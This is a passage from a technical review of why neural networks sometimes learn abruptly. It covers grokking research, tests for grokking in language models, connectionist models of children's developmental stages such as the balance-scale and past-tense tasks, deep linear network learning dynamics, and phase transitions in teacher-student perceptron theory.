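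They trace the delay to a change in how the network learns. While the weights *w* are still close to their starting values *w*₀,

output ≈ (output at *w*₀) + (slope of the output at *w*₀) × (*w* − *w*₀)

In what researchers call lazy training, the network learns only how to weight a fixed set of features, which its random starting weights determine. In rich training, the features themselves change. Fixed features may be enough to fit the training examples but poorly suited to the rule behind them.

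In the paper's main example, the network receives *D* numbers and must learn the square of one particular combination of them. It needs on the order of *D*² examples to generalise if its features are fixed, but on the order of *D* if it adapts them. If *D* is 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. Given 1,000 examples, a network that starts out lazy can fit them early but generalises only after its features change.

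Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the training answers, so the features barely change before the training loss is low. Raising the constant lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, including in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

Lazy training and circuit efficiency may be parts of the same explanation. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the network quickly approaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay starts or speeds up the drift. Efficiency would then help determine where the network ends up, and the strength of the lazy phase would help determine how long it takes to get there. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes it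 as still unclear whether weight size causes late generalisation or only changes along with it.

### Timing memorisation and generalisation separately

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how fast networks memorise and generalise. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime number *p*. They measured the time to generalise as the number of epochs a network took to get 99 per cent of the held-out questions right. To time memorisation alone, they trained networks of the same size on an equal number of questions with random answers, and counted the epochs until the networks got 99 per cent of those right.

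Song and Ye found a delay only in networks large enough to memorise the training set faster than they could generalise. They estimated that their networks could store 0.785 bits per parameter. For *p* = 113, half of the table contains 6,328 answers of about 6.8 bits each, so around 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorise them. Yet networks with much more capacity than they needed still generalised without a delay.

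They summarised the times with two fitted formulas. For a network with *N* parameters,

epochs to generalise = *A* × *p*^(−0.452) × *N*^(−1.11)

epochs to memorise = *B* × e^(15.5*f*)

where *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill, *A* is about 8 × 10⁸ and *B* about 2.9. For *p* = 113 the formulas give:

| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
| --- | --- | --- |
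| 150,000 | 880 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 |
| 10,000,000 | 3 | 2 |

Larger networks memorise and generalise faster, but as size increases, memorisation at first speeds up much more. The two take equal time at about 240,000 parameters, more than four times as many as a network needs to store the answers.

Song and Ye compared this crossing point with the smallest network that showed a delay from all ten random seeds. Across ten primes, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. But the delay typically began in networks about 32 per cent smaller than the crossing point, and the gap changed with the training settings. The crossing point is therefore a good guide to which tables need larger networks to grok, but not to the exact size.

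The last row of the table shows generalisation becoming faster again in very large networks, so grokking should occur only between two crossing points. A larger prime means more answers to memorise and more examples to learn from, which moves the crossing points closer together. In the fitted formulas, they meet at a prime of about 168, with a 95 per cent interval from 149 to 193. Beyond that, no size of network should grok consistently, because generalising is always faster than memorising.

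Song and Ye had fitted the formulas to primes up to 139, so larger primes were a real test. Consistent grokking did disappear as the primes grew, but not exactly at the predicted boundary of 168. They found five cases beyond it, at primes 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

Song and Ye also define grokking broadly, counting any positive delay. At a million parameters, their formulas give a gap of only 14 epochs between memorisation and generalisation. In the main example from Power and colleagues, held-out accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps. Knowing which process finishes first doesn't explain a delay that long. Song and Ye acknowledge that the measured time to generalise may include time spent memorising.

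Larger networks can take longer to generalise. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers on tables with about a hundred entries. On the easiest version of one task, the median time to generalise rose from 700 epochs with 12,000 parameters to 2,300 with 50 million. On a harder version, 7 of 12 small networks generalised within the time limit, but none of the 12 largest did. Ootani also cites earlier work in which changing how the computer rounded numbers altered whether 16 to 19 per cent of runs grokked, so a single run is weak evidence about any network size.

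### Delays with no new method to find

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It has no features to adapt, yet it can also generalise long after it fits its training data. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators: A Solvable Model that Groks without Understanding*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained one linear model to imitate another and worked out its learning curves exactly.

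The delay arises because some combinations of inputs vary little in the training data. Errors in the corresponding weights barely affect the training loss, so training corrects them slowly. If a combination has variance *ν* in the training data, then after *t* steps with learning rate η,

contribution to training loss ∝ *ν* × e^(−4η*νt*)

contribution to held-out loss ∝ e^(−4η*νt*)

The errors that last longest have a small *ν*, so they add little to the training loss, but they count fully in the held-out loss. With nine weights for every ten training examples, the held-out loss late in training is about 380 times the training loss, although both are falling steadily.

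Levi and colleagues then count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a fixed tolerance. Accuracy reaches about 95 per cent when the loss falls to a quarter of that tolerance. The training loss gets there first, when the held-out loss is still 95 times the tolerance. For a very small tolerance and a learning rate of 0.01, their formula gives a further wait of about 56,000 steps, which looks roughly like this:

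| Share of the wait | Held-out loss ÷ tolerance | Held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95 | 8% |
| 25% | 21 | 17% |
| 50% | 4.9 | 35% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 66% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 95% |

The held-out loss shrinks by the same factor in each quarter of the delay, and nothing special happens in the model when the loss falls below the tolerance. With one weight for every ten examples, the delay is only about 40 steps.

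"Without understanding" seems too strong to me. The model learns the correct rule and applies it to new cases, which is understanding in the working sense, even though it doesn't acquire the rule at any particular moment. The threshold also can't explain the original grokking experiments, where the held-out loss itself stayed high or rose for a long time before it fell.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that a delay can occur without a right-or-wrong threshold. They studied ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) in models with more weights than training examples, and measured the squared error. They proved that the model fits the training data early, does badly on new data for a long time afterwards, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error on new data.

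Their simplest case has a correct answer of zero for every input. The training examples say nothing about some combinations of the weights, so only weight decay can remove the random values those combinations started with:

value after *t* steps = starting value × (1 − ηα)^*t*

If η is 0.1 and α is 0.001, the squared error from these leftovers takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 1% of its original size, or about 2,300 with ten times as much weight decay. Tuning can therefore lengthen the delay or remove it, and Xu and colleagues found similar effects in small nonlinear networks. In this case, the late improvement comes entirely from losing the random starting values.

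The improvement isn't sudden either, since the error falls fastest at the beginning according to the formula. But it falls by only 2 per cent in the first 100 steps, so it looks like a long plateau followed by a drop when plotted on a logarithmic time axis, as in Xu and colleagues' graphs.

Some linear models show a delay even under ordinary right-or-wrong grading with no error tolerance. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) studied a model that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary have most of the influence, and if more of them belong to one class, they can push the boundary out of place. The displacement then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, so it is still about half as large at step 1,000,000 as at step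 1,000.

Weight decay can even prevent generalisation. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, gave a simple model one faint but perfectly reliable clue and hundreds of irrelevant ones. The model first fitted the training labels using chance patterns in the irrelevant clues and learned the reliable one later. This delay occurred without weight decay, and too much weight decay kept the model from ever reaching 95 per cent accuracy on new data. The result is compatible with Varma and colleagues' idea of efficiency, because using a faint clue takes large weights, which makes the general solution the less efficient one here. Gning and Dohmatob warn that different mechanisms can produce similar learning curves, so a delay alone doesn't identify its cause.

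### Whether language models grok

In the original experiments, a network fitted a fixed set of examples, kept training on them and generalised much later. A language model is trained on most of its text only once, its loss is usually still falling, and nobody has divided the text into training and held-out examples of each skill. Researchers who look for grokking in language models therefore have to choose substitute measures of both memorisation and generalisation.

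In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten copies of OLMoE saved at even intervals during its training. They counted a passage of training text as memorised once its loss stayed low and close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. They matched groups of training passages with benchmark questions on similar content. In each of the four mathematics pairs they plotted, the benchmark score rose only after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off. Groups memorised later tended to have longer delays before the matching score rose. They found no point at which the whole model generalised, and described the grokking as local.

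A low loss on a passage doesn't show that the model has memorised it. Li and colleagues point out that the loss may level off before the model reaches the passage in training, in which case the model must be using what it learned from other text. Predicting the wording of a mathematics page may also be easier than solving a problem on the same topic, which would produce a delay even if the model never switched from memorised answers to a general method.

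The jumps in the benchmark scores partly result from how Li and colleagues grouped the questions. They grouped them by the step after which the model consistently answered each one correctly, so each group's score is bound to rise around that step. Psychologists create the same effect when they line up learners' records at the moment of success. The timing is also coarse, because it is based on only ten copies of the model from a training run of five trillion tokens.

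Their measurements inside the model are more informative. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts. After the loss on a set of passages had levelled off, the model began sending different passages through more similar combinations of experts. So its internal processing was still changing, though this doesn't establish that the change caused the better benchmark scores.

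Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, objected that Li and colleagues' fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the effect comes from pretraining. They tested their own models without fine-tuning, using sentence pairs from BLiMP. For each pair, they picked out the phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" versus "this sketches". They counted the pair as exposed if either version appeared word for word in the model's training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

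They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and recorded when accuracy on each group first reached 80 per cent. In the 60-million-parameter models, the unexposed pairs reached that level 100 to 900 steps after the exposed ones for five types of grammar, while a sixth type showed no lag. Random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long. For most of the five types, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two sentences also grew while accuracy was rising, so the improvement wasn't just due to right-or-wrong scoring. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout.

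This is reasonable evidence that the models handled familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but weaker evidence that they memorised first and generalised later. The words in phrases that appear in the training text are probably more common, and the random divisions didn't control for that, so the models may have applied the same grammatical rule to common words first. Some exposed pairs may also have appeared only in their ungrammatical form, which would be little help to a model relying on memory. The lag also depends on the 80 per cent cutoff, since two curves can rise steadily and still cross it at different times.

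Muckatira and colleagues call the result an analogue of grokking, but the analogy is loose because their models hadn't fitted the training text, and the lags, of at most 900 steps, occurred while the overall loss was still falling. The sample also doesn't show how common such lags are, because the researchers kept only six of BLiMP's 67 types of sentence pair for the test, leaving out those that the models learned too early or never learned well.

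Varma and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect less abrupt changes in language models than in small networks that learn modular arithmetic. The abrupt change in those networks depends on one group of memorising circuits forming quickly and one group of general circuits forming slowly, with none forming at intermediate speeds. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they form.

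## Stages of development in neural network models of children's learning

Children seem to acquire some ideas in stages. A three-year-old who watches someone pour water from one glass into a wider one will say there is now less water, but a few years later the same child won't make that mistake. The psychologist Jean Piaget attributed many such errors to a single stage of development. In the late 1980s, psychologists began using small neural networks to find out whether stages require a sudden change in the learner or can result from many small adjustments.

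### Four rules for a balance scale

The most closely studied case is a task that Piaget devised with Bärbel Inhelder. A child sees a beam with evenly spaced pegs on either side of a pivot, with weights on one peg on each side. The experimenter holds the beam still and asks which side would go down if released. To be right every time, the child has to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

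Robert Siegler proposed that children follow one of four rules, which McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, summarise:

- **Rule I:** the side with more weight goes down, and equal weights balance.
- **Rule II:** the same, except that when the weights are equal, the side with the greater distance goes down.
- **Rule III:** weight and distance both count, but the child guesses when they point to different sides.
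- **Rule IV:** the side with the larger product goes down.

Siegler used six types of problem, and each rule predicts a different pattern of correct answers:

| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and distances both equal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the weights differ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the distances differ | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
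| Conflict, heavier side goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, more distant side goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, sides balance | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

In the fourth row, a child who moves from Rule II to Rule III does worse on a problem because the child has learned something true about it.

About 90 per cent of the children Siegler tested fitted one of the rules. Children up to about seven mostly fitted Rule I, and university students mostly fitted Rule III or IV. But a child could be at Rule III on this task and at Rule I on a similar one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a general stage.

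### A network that goes through the rules

James McClelland described a network that learns this task in *Parallel distributed processing*, published in 1989. It has 20 input units, with one for each weight from 1 to 5 and one for each distance from 1 to 5 on each side of the beam. Nothing in the input indicates that 3 lies between 2 and 4, so the network has to learn the order. Two hidden units receive only the weights and two receive only the distances. All four connect to two output units, one for each side. McClelland took the more active output as the answer if it led by more than a third, and otherwise counted the answer as "balance".

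The task has 625 possible problems, and in 125 of them the distances are equal. McClelland included each of those 125 five or ten times in the training set, so they made up 56 or 71 per cent of it instead of 20. He did this to reflect the assumption that children have more experience with differences in weight than with differences in distance.

He trained the network four times, testing it after every 100 problems. For about the first ten tests, it answered "balance" to everything. It then changed quickly to Rule I and stayed there for some time. After a short, unstable period of Rule II, it moved to Rule III, and it sometimes reached Rule IV. After the initial period, 85 per cent of the tests fitted one of the four rules, although the network contained no rules.

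McClelland and Jenkins looked at the connections in one of these runs. At test 20, early in the Rule I period, the connections for weight were already organised and those for distance had hardly changed. By test 40, the distance connections had begun to organise but were still too weak to push the outputs past the cutoff, so the network's answers still followed Rule I. Part of the plateau therefore came from the scoring, as it did on the benchmarks that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined.

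The rest comes from the way layered networks learn. The training rule changes each connection in proportion to its effect on the error. A connection into a hidden unit has little effect while the connections out of that unit are weak, so it changes slowly. The outgoing connections also change slowly, because at first the hidden unit's activity is only weakly related to the right answer. As either set improves, the other changes faster.

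If learning continues during the plateau, the same lesson should have different effects early and late in it. Siegler had found this in children. He let five- and eight-year-olds who followed Rule I watch what the beam did on conflict problems. Most of the eight-year-olds moved to Rule II or III, while the five-year-olds stayed at Rule I or became inconsistent. McClelland and Jenkins gave conflict problems to copies of the network from early and late in the plateau. The copy from test 20 gradually fell back to random answers, but the copy from test 40 reached Rule II after seeing the set once. Similarly, the two OLMo 2 copies scored the same in mathematics but gained very different amounts from further training.

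Siegler also found that young Rule I children could rarely put the weights back on the correct pegs from memory. Once he had taught them to notice distance, they could learn from conflict problems. Jenkins reproduced this result in a similar network. Training the network to classify distances did not change its answers, but it then learned to use distance from the conflict problems. Without that training, it had learned nothing from them. These experiments are better evidence of hidden progress than the shape of the curve, because they test what the learner can do with new information.

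However, the stages depend on two choices McClelland made. He varied weight more often than distance in the training problems, without which the network would learn both at the same speed, and he gave weight and distance separate hidden units, without which the stages would be much less clear. So the model shows that small steps can produce stages under some conditions, but not that children meet those conditions. The network also never fully mastered Rule IV, which probably takes explicit multiplication, and it sometimes favoured one side of the beam for no reason, which children don't do.

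### Testing for a true discontinuity

A quick change isn't necessarily a discontinuous one. To separate the two, Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, turned to catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in conditions can produce jumps in behaviour. The simplest suitable model is the cusp. In it, the stable levels of behaviour *x* satisfy

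*x*³ = *ax* + *b*

where *a* and *b* are conditions that can change smoothly. Suppose *a* is 3. If *b* rises slowly from a low value, *x* creeps up to −1. When *b* reaches 2 that level disappears, and *x* jumps to 2. If *b* then falls, *x* stays high until *b* reaches −2 and jumps down from 1 to −2. Between those two values of *b*, the system can be at either level, depending on where it came from. If *a* is zero or negative, there is only one level for each *b* and no jump.

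For the balance scale, *x* represents success on problems where only the distances differ. The difference in distance plays the part of *b*, and the number of weights on the pegs plays the part of *a*. The model then predicts five signs, called catastrophe flags:

- **Bimodality:** scores cluster around two levels.
- **Inaccessibility:** few scores fall in between.
- **Sudden jump:** a small change in conditions moves a child from one level to the other.
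- **Hysteresis:** the child changes back at a different point from where the first change happened.
- **Divergence:** the two levels move further apart as *a* grows.

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations and found no evidence of stage transitions. They concluded that such networks can't reproduce the positive results of similar tests on children. They also simulated a task in which the correct way of sorting items changes partway through. The networks' behaviour was consistent with learning links between particular stimuli and responses, but not with acquiring rules.

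Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, looked for the flags in groups of 314 and 302 children aged 6 to 10. In the first experiment, the test for jumps and hysteresis was a series of nine problems with equal weights, in which the difference in distance rose from one peg to five and then fell back to one. A child using Rule I would answer "balance" every time and a child using Rule II would always be right, so the children of interest were those who changed their answers during the series. Jansen and van der Maas found every flag except divergence and considered this strong support for a discontinuous change.

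Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, gave the same test to McClelland's network. The original version showed two clusters of scores but no jumps or hysteresis. It couldn't have shown either, because its connections stayed fixed during the test, so it always answered the same question the same way.

They then added random noise and a simple form of attention. If the outputs were 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right, for example, the network's answer was "left". The program then adjusted how strongly the hidden units responded to weight and distance to bring the outputs closer to 1 and 0. Answering one distance problem correctly could therefore make the network more sensitive to distance on the next.

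| Pattern in the series | Children | Original network | Extended network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the right answer and keeps to it (sudden jump) | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Changes back, but at a smaller difference (hysteresis) | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Changes back at the same difference | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network shows that hysteresis isn't proof of a discontinuity. In the cusp, hysteresis arises because two levels are stable under the same conditions, whereas in the network it arises because earlier questions changed the network's attention, and so changed the conditions. A nine-question test can't distinguish these two causes. The evidence from the children is also thin, since 2.2 per cent is seven children. In a control series where only the shade of the weights changed, 2.9 per cent showed a sudden jump, so some of the jumps may have nothing to do with distance.

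The larger jumps are harder for Schapiro and McClelland to explain. Of the 26 children who made one, 13 did so when the difference rose from one peg to two, as a child already somewhat sensitive to distance might. But 11 didn't jump until the difference was four or five pegs. Schapiro and McClelland's network never jumped at four, and they didn't test it at five.

The children also took a short test before and after the series, on which Rule I gives a score of 1 and Rule II a score of 4. Of the 54 who started at 1 and improved, 31 moved to 2 or 3, which Schapiro and McClelland regard as a sign of gradual change. But the other 23 skipped those scores, and a child who switched rules halfway through the second test would also have scored 2 or 3. Schapiro and McClelland accept that the change may be abrupt in some children.

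Measures that allow in-between answers give stronger support to the gradual view. Children are more likely to follow an advanced rule when the products of weight and distance on the two sides differ a lot, although Jansen and van der Maas argued that this happens only with extreme differences. Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson let people adjust the weight on one side until they thought the beam would balance, and found that sensitivity to distance increased between the ages of 9 and 20. McClelland and Jenkins note that this could mean either that individuals relied on distance more or that more individuals relied on it. Group averages often can't distinguish between these explanations.

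Researchers also dispute the statistics. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) objects that Siegler's cutoff for assigning a child to a rule was arbitrary, and instead estimates the number of rules from the data. Schapiro and McClelland reply that this method assumes separate classes from the start. Other researchers turned to networks that add hidden units as they learn, which Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) describe as a model of growth. Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007) used such networks to re-examine the balance-scale models in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*. Van der Maas, who had tried to prove Piaget's hypothesis with the water-pouring task, later wrote in an online text hosted by the Santa Fe Institute that "whether I succeeded in proving the stage theory is debatable."

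### Getting worse before getting better

Some abilities disappear for a while and then come back, so performance plotted against age forms a U-shaped curve. McClelland and Jenkins give the example of the sentence "The man was bitten by the dog". Young children understand it, apparently because they know which of the two usually bites. Older children misread it because they take the first noun as the one that acts. Even older children understand it again because they have learned the passive.

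The best-known case is the English past tense. Many children say "went", later sometimes say "goed", and finally settle on "went". The traditional explanation is that they first memorise words and then discover the rule of adding *-ed*, which they apply too widely. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) challenged this explanation with a network that converts the sounds of a verb into those of its past tense and has no separate rule. They trained it first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. The network then began adding *-ed* to irregular verbs that it had previously got right.

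Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the U-shape came from the experimenters' choice of when to add which verbs to the training. The share of regular verbs had gone from 20 to 80 per cent in one step, and Pinker and Prince found no such change in children's vocabularies when the errors begin.

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman answered Pinker and Prince's objection with networks that had a hidden layer. In 1991 they kept an artificial vocabulary fixed throughout training, and accuracy on individual verbs still dipped at different times. In 1993 they let the vocabulary grow gradually and again found *-ed* errors on irregular verbs. The objection is therefore a good one against the original demonstration, but this kind of error doesn't require an abrupt change in the training data. Their results still depended on the mix of regular and irregular verbs they chose. Scattered dips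 also fit children better than a single large one, since a child who says "goed" usually gets most other irregular verbs right in the same period.

### Deriving stages from small steps

McClelland and Jenkins explained in words why learning speeds up in a layered network. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations for learning in a simpler type, the deep linear network, in which each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. Extra layers don't let such a network compute anything new, but they change how it learns.

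The theory first splits the training data into independent patterns. Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. These data split into four patterns: what all the items have in common, animals against plants, canary against salmon, and oak against rose. Each pattern has a strength *s*, which is larger the more items and properties it covers. Here the strengths are 2.6, 1.7, 1 and 1.

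For each distinction, let *u* be the weight that carries it from the input to the hidden layer and *v* the weight that carries it on to the output. The network's response to the distinction is *a* = *uv*, and training is complete when *a* equals *s*. The error is ½(*s* − *uv*)², so training in very small steps gives

τ × (rate of change of *u*) = *v*(*s* − *uv*)

τ × (rate of change of *v*) = *u*(*s* − *uv*)

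where τ sets the time scale. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, just as McClelland and Jenkins described. If *u* and *v* start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

τ × (rate of change of *a*) = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

Growth is slow at first because *a* is small, and slow at the end because *s* − *a* is small. With a starting value of *a*₀, the solution is

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

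The formula also gives two useful times:

time until half learned = τ × ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1) / (2*s*)

time from 10 to 90 per cent learned = τ × ln 81 / (2*s*)

With *a*₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, a distinction of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and one of strength 1 at time 3.45. Their rises from 10 to 90 per cent take 0.55 and 2.2. If the data contains just these two, training goes like this:

| Time | Strength 4 learned | Strength 1 learned | Total squared error, (*s* − *a*)² |
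| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 16.6 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.06 |

The error falls steeply, levels off and then falls again. Nothing in the formula is discontinuous, and the weaker distinction grows throughout the pause.

In the same setting, the response of a network without a hidden layer would instead approach *s* as *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)). This curve rises fastest at the start and takes equally long for strong and weak distinctions. Association grows along the same form of curve in Harris's model of conditioning. So in the linear case, both the plateau and the order of the stages depend on having more than one layer.

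The size of the starting weights affects when each rise begins, but not how long it lasts. Making *a*₀ ten times smaller delays the rise for the weaker distinction by 1.15 units of time and for the stronger by 0.29. If the starting weights are small enough, each rise takes up a tiny part of the run and looks like a vertical step on a graph of the whole run.

Broad categories usually have greater strength than fine ones, so the network learns them first. Frank Keil had found a similar order in children's judgements about which sentences make sense. Some young children accepted "The rock is asleep" but rejected "The rock is an hour long", as if they separated objects from events before they separated living things from lifeless ones. Saxe and colleagues also trained an ordinary nonlinear network on plants and animals. Like their linear network, it separated animals from plants first in its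 internal representations, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

The order depends on the data, though, so a fine distinction that turns up very often could be stronger than a broad one that rarely matters. McClelland's extra copies of the equal-distance problems probably worked similarly, by making weight the stronger of two distinctions, although his network wasn't linear. The exact solution also requires uncorrelated inputs and very small starting connection weights.

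### From one plateau to the next in other networks

Each plateau in the linear network lies near a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the loss is flat but slopes down in some direction further away, like a mountain pass. At the first saddle point, all the weights are zero. At the second, in the two-distinction example, the network has learned only the stronger distinction. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

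The theory can predict learning in some nonlinear networks. A 2025 paper, *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*, describes a model in which the distinctions are ready-made skills, some needed more often than others. Each skill follows an S-shaped learning curve, and the common ones come first. With its constants set using only the first skill, the model closely predicted how a two-layer nonlinear network learned the others, on a mixture of switch-and-bulb puzzles like the one Michaud and colleagues used. This prediction relies on knowing the skills and their frequencies in advance.

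For deeper networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies networks whose standard nonlinear units output zero for any negative input. Earlier researchers had seen several plateaus in such networks, but theories of deep nonlinear networks had covered only cases where the networks behave like linear ones. The paper analyses how training leaves the first saddle. It also mentions an interpretation in which training alternates between bringing a new neuron into use and adjusting the mix of those already in use, so each drop in the loss corresponds to added complexity.

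According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved the full sequence only for certain linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data. Proving it for the whole training of deeper networks remains an open problem. Zhang, Saxe and Latham have since used saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, to explain why several architectures favour simple solutions.

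Larger networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. A 2026 review, *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cites studies in which networks first learn differences between category averages, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more complicated relationships. Early in training, language models form a subnetwork that predicts the next word from the current word alone. The review cautions that networks may instead favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may just happen to be the common ones in natural data. Saxe and colleagues' formula can't distinguish between these explanations, because *s* is larger both for broad distinctions and for frequent ones.

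## Phase transitions in the statistical physics of learning

The steep rises in Saxe and colleagues' networks are continuous, but physicists have also studied learning problems in which an ideal learner's error jumps to a lower value. The jump comes as the learner gets more data, not as it trains for longer, and it is truly discontinuous only in an infinitely large network.

The standard setting has two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed random weights and labels a set of random inputs. The student learns the teacher's rule from these labelled examples alone. Because theorists know the rule, they can calculate exactly how close the student has come to it.

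Theorists summarise the state of the student with an order parameter, a single number that describes a system with many parts. In a magnet, it is the average direction in which the atoms point. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a continuous transition, it starts to change at a definite point but does not jump, as when a cooling piece of iron becomes magnetic. Both kinds of transition are exact only in the infinite-size limit, so for learning problems theorists let the number of weights go to infinity while keeping the number of examples per weight, α, fixed.

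### Counting the students that fit the data

The simplest case is the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the total. If each of its *N* weights can only be +1 or −1, there are 2^*N* possible students, and we can count how many agree with the teacher on every example so far.

The order parameter is the overlap *R*, the share of weights on which student and teacher agree minus the share on which they disagree. A perfect copy has an overlap of 1 and a random student has one near 0. The number of students at overlap *R* is about e^(*N* × *s*), where *s* is the entropy:

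*s*(*R*) = −((1 + *R*)/2) ln((1 + *R*)/2) − ((1 − *R*)/2) ln((1 − *R*)/2)

If the inputs point in all directions equally often, a student at overlap *R* gives a wrong answer with probability arccos(*R*)/π. It has to be right α*N* times in a row to survive, so the average number of survivors is about e^(*N* × *g*), where

*g*(*R*) = *s*(*R*) + α ln(1 − arccos(*R*)/π)

The number of survivors at that overlap grows exponentially with *N* when *g* is positive, and a large network has practically none when *g* is negative. At an overlap of 0.5, for example, a quarter of the weights are wrong and the student gets a third of inputs wrong. The entropy is 0.562 and each extra example per weight subtracts 0.405, so practically none of these students survive once α exceeds about 1.39.

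Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, used this count to limit the error of any student that fits the data. The formula gives the following range for the teacher's surviving rivals:

| Examples per weight | Lowest error of a rival | Highest error of a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 8% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 43% |
| 1.4 | 19% | 32% |
| 1.448 | 25% | 25% |
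| 1.5 | no rivals | no rivals |

More data eliminates the best rivals as well as the worst. A student with one wrong weight out of 10,000 errs on only 0.6 per cent of inputs, but there are only 10,000 such students, and each must classify more than 10,000 examples correctly to survive. Mediocre students are more likely to fail each example, but there are so many more of them that some survive longer. The last to be eliminated have an overlap of about 0.7 with the teacher. When they disappear, the highest possible error drops from about 25 per cent to zero, because all the students closer to the teacher have already been eliminated.

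Haussler and colleagues warn that the error itself may not jump when a limit on it does. The count also puts the threshold too high, because similar students tend to survive or fail together. A few unlucky sets of examples can therefore leave enormous numbers of rivals and raise the average, while a typical set leaves none. Györgyi (1990) and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, instead analyzed a typical set. They used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that had no rigorous proof, and put the jump at about 1.245 examples per weight. According to Haussler and colleagues, computer searches through every possible student, for networks of up to 32 weights, are consistent with this result.

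Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, later proved the formula behind the prediction and used it to calculate that the jump occurs at about 1.249. The order parameter itself jumps here, so no choice of metric could make the change gradual.

But the jump depends on the details of the problem. Barbier and colleagues found no jump when some of the teacher's weights were zero and the rest followed a bell curve. In that case, the lowest possible error falls smoothly as the amount of data grows, and ordinary logistic regression comes very close to achieving it.

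Whether the error falls suddenly or gradually can depend as much on the teacher's rule as on the kind of student. In another example from Haussler and colleagues, each student is a list of conditions that must all hold for the answer to be yes. If the true answer is always yes, each example rules out about half of the remaining conditions, and the upper limit on the error falls suddenly once the number of examples passes log₂ *N*. If it is always no, the limit falls gradually.

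### Learners that stay stuck

Even when only the teacher fits the data, a learner has to find it among 2^*N* candidates. Barbier and colleagues analysed approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly revises its estimate of each weight using its estimates of all the others. It finds the teacher only above about 1.493 examples per weight, although the data are enough to determine the teacher above 1.249. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that does better between these two values and suspect that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

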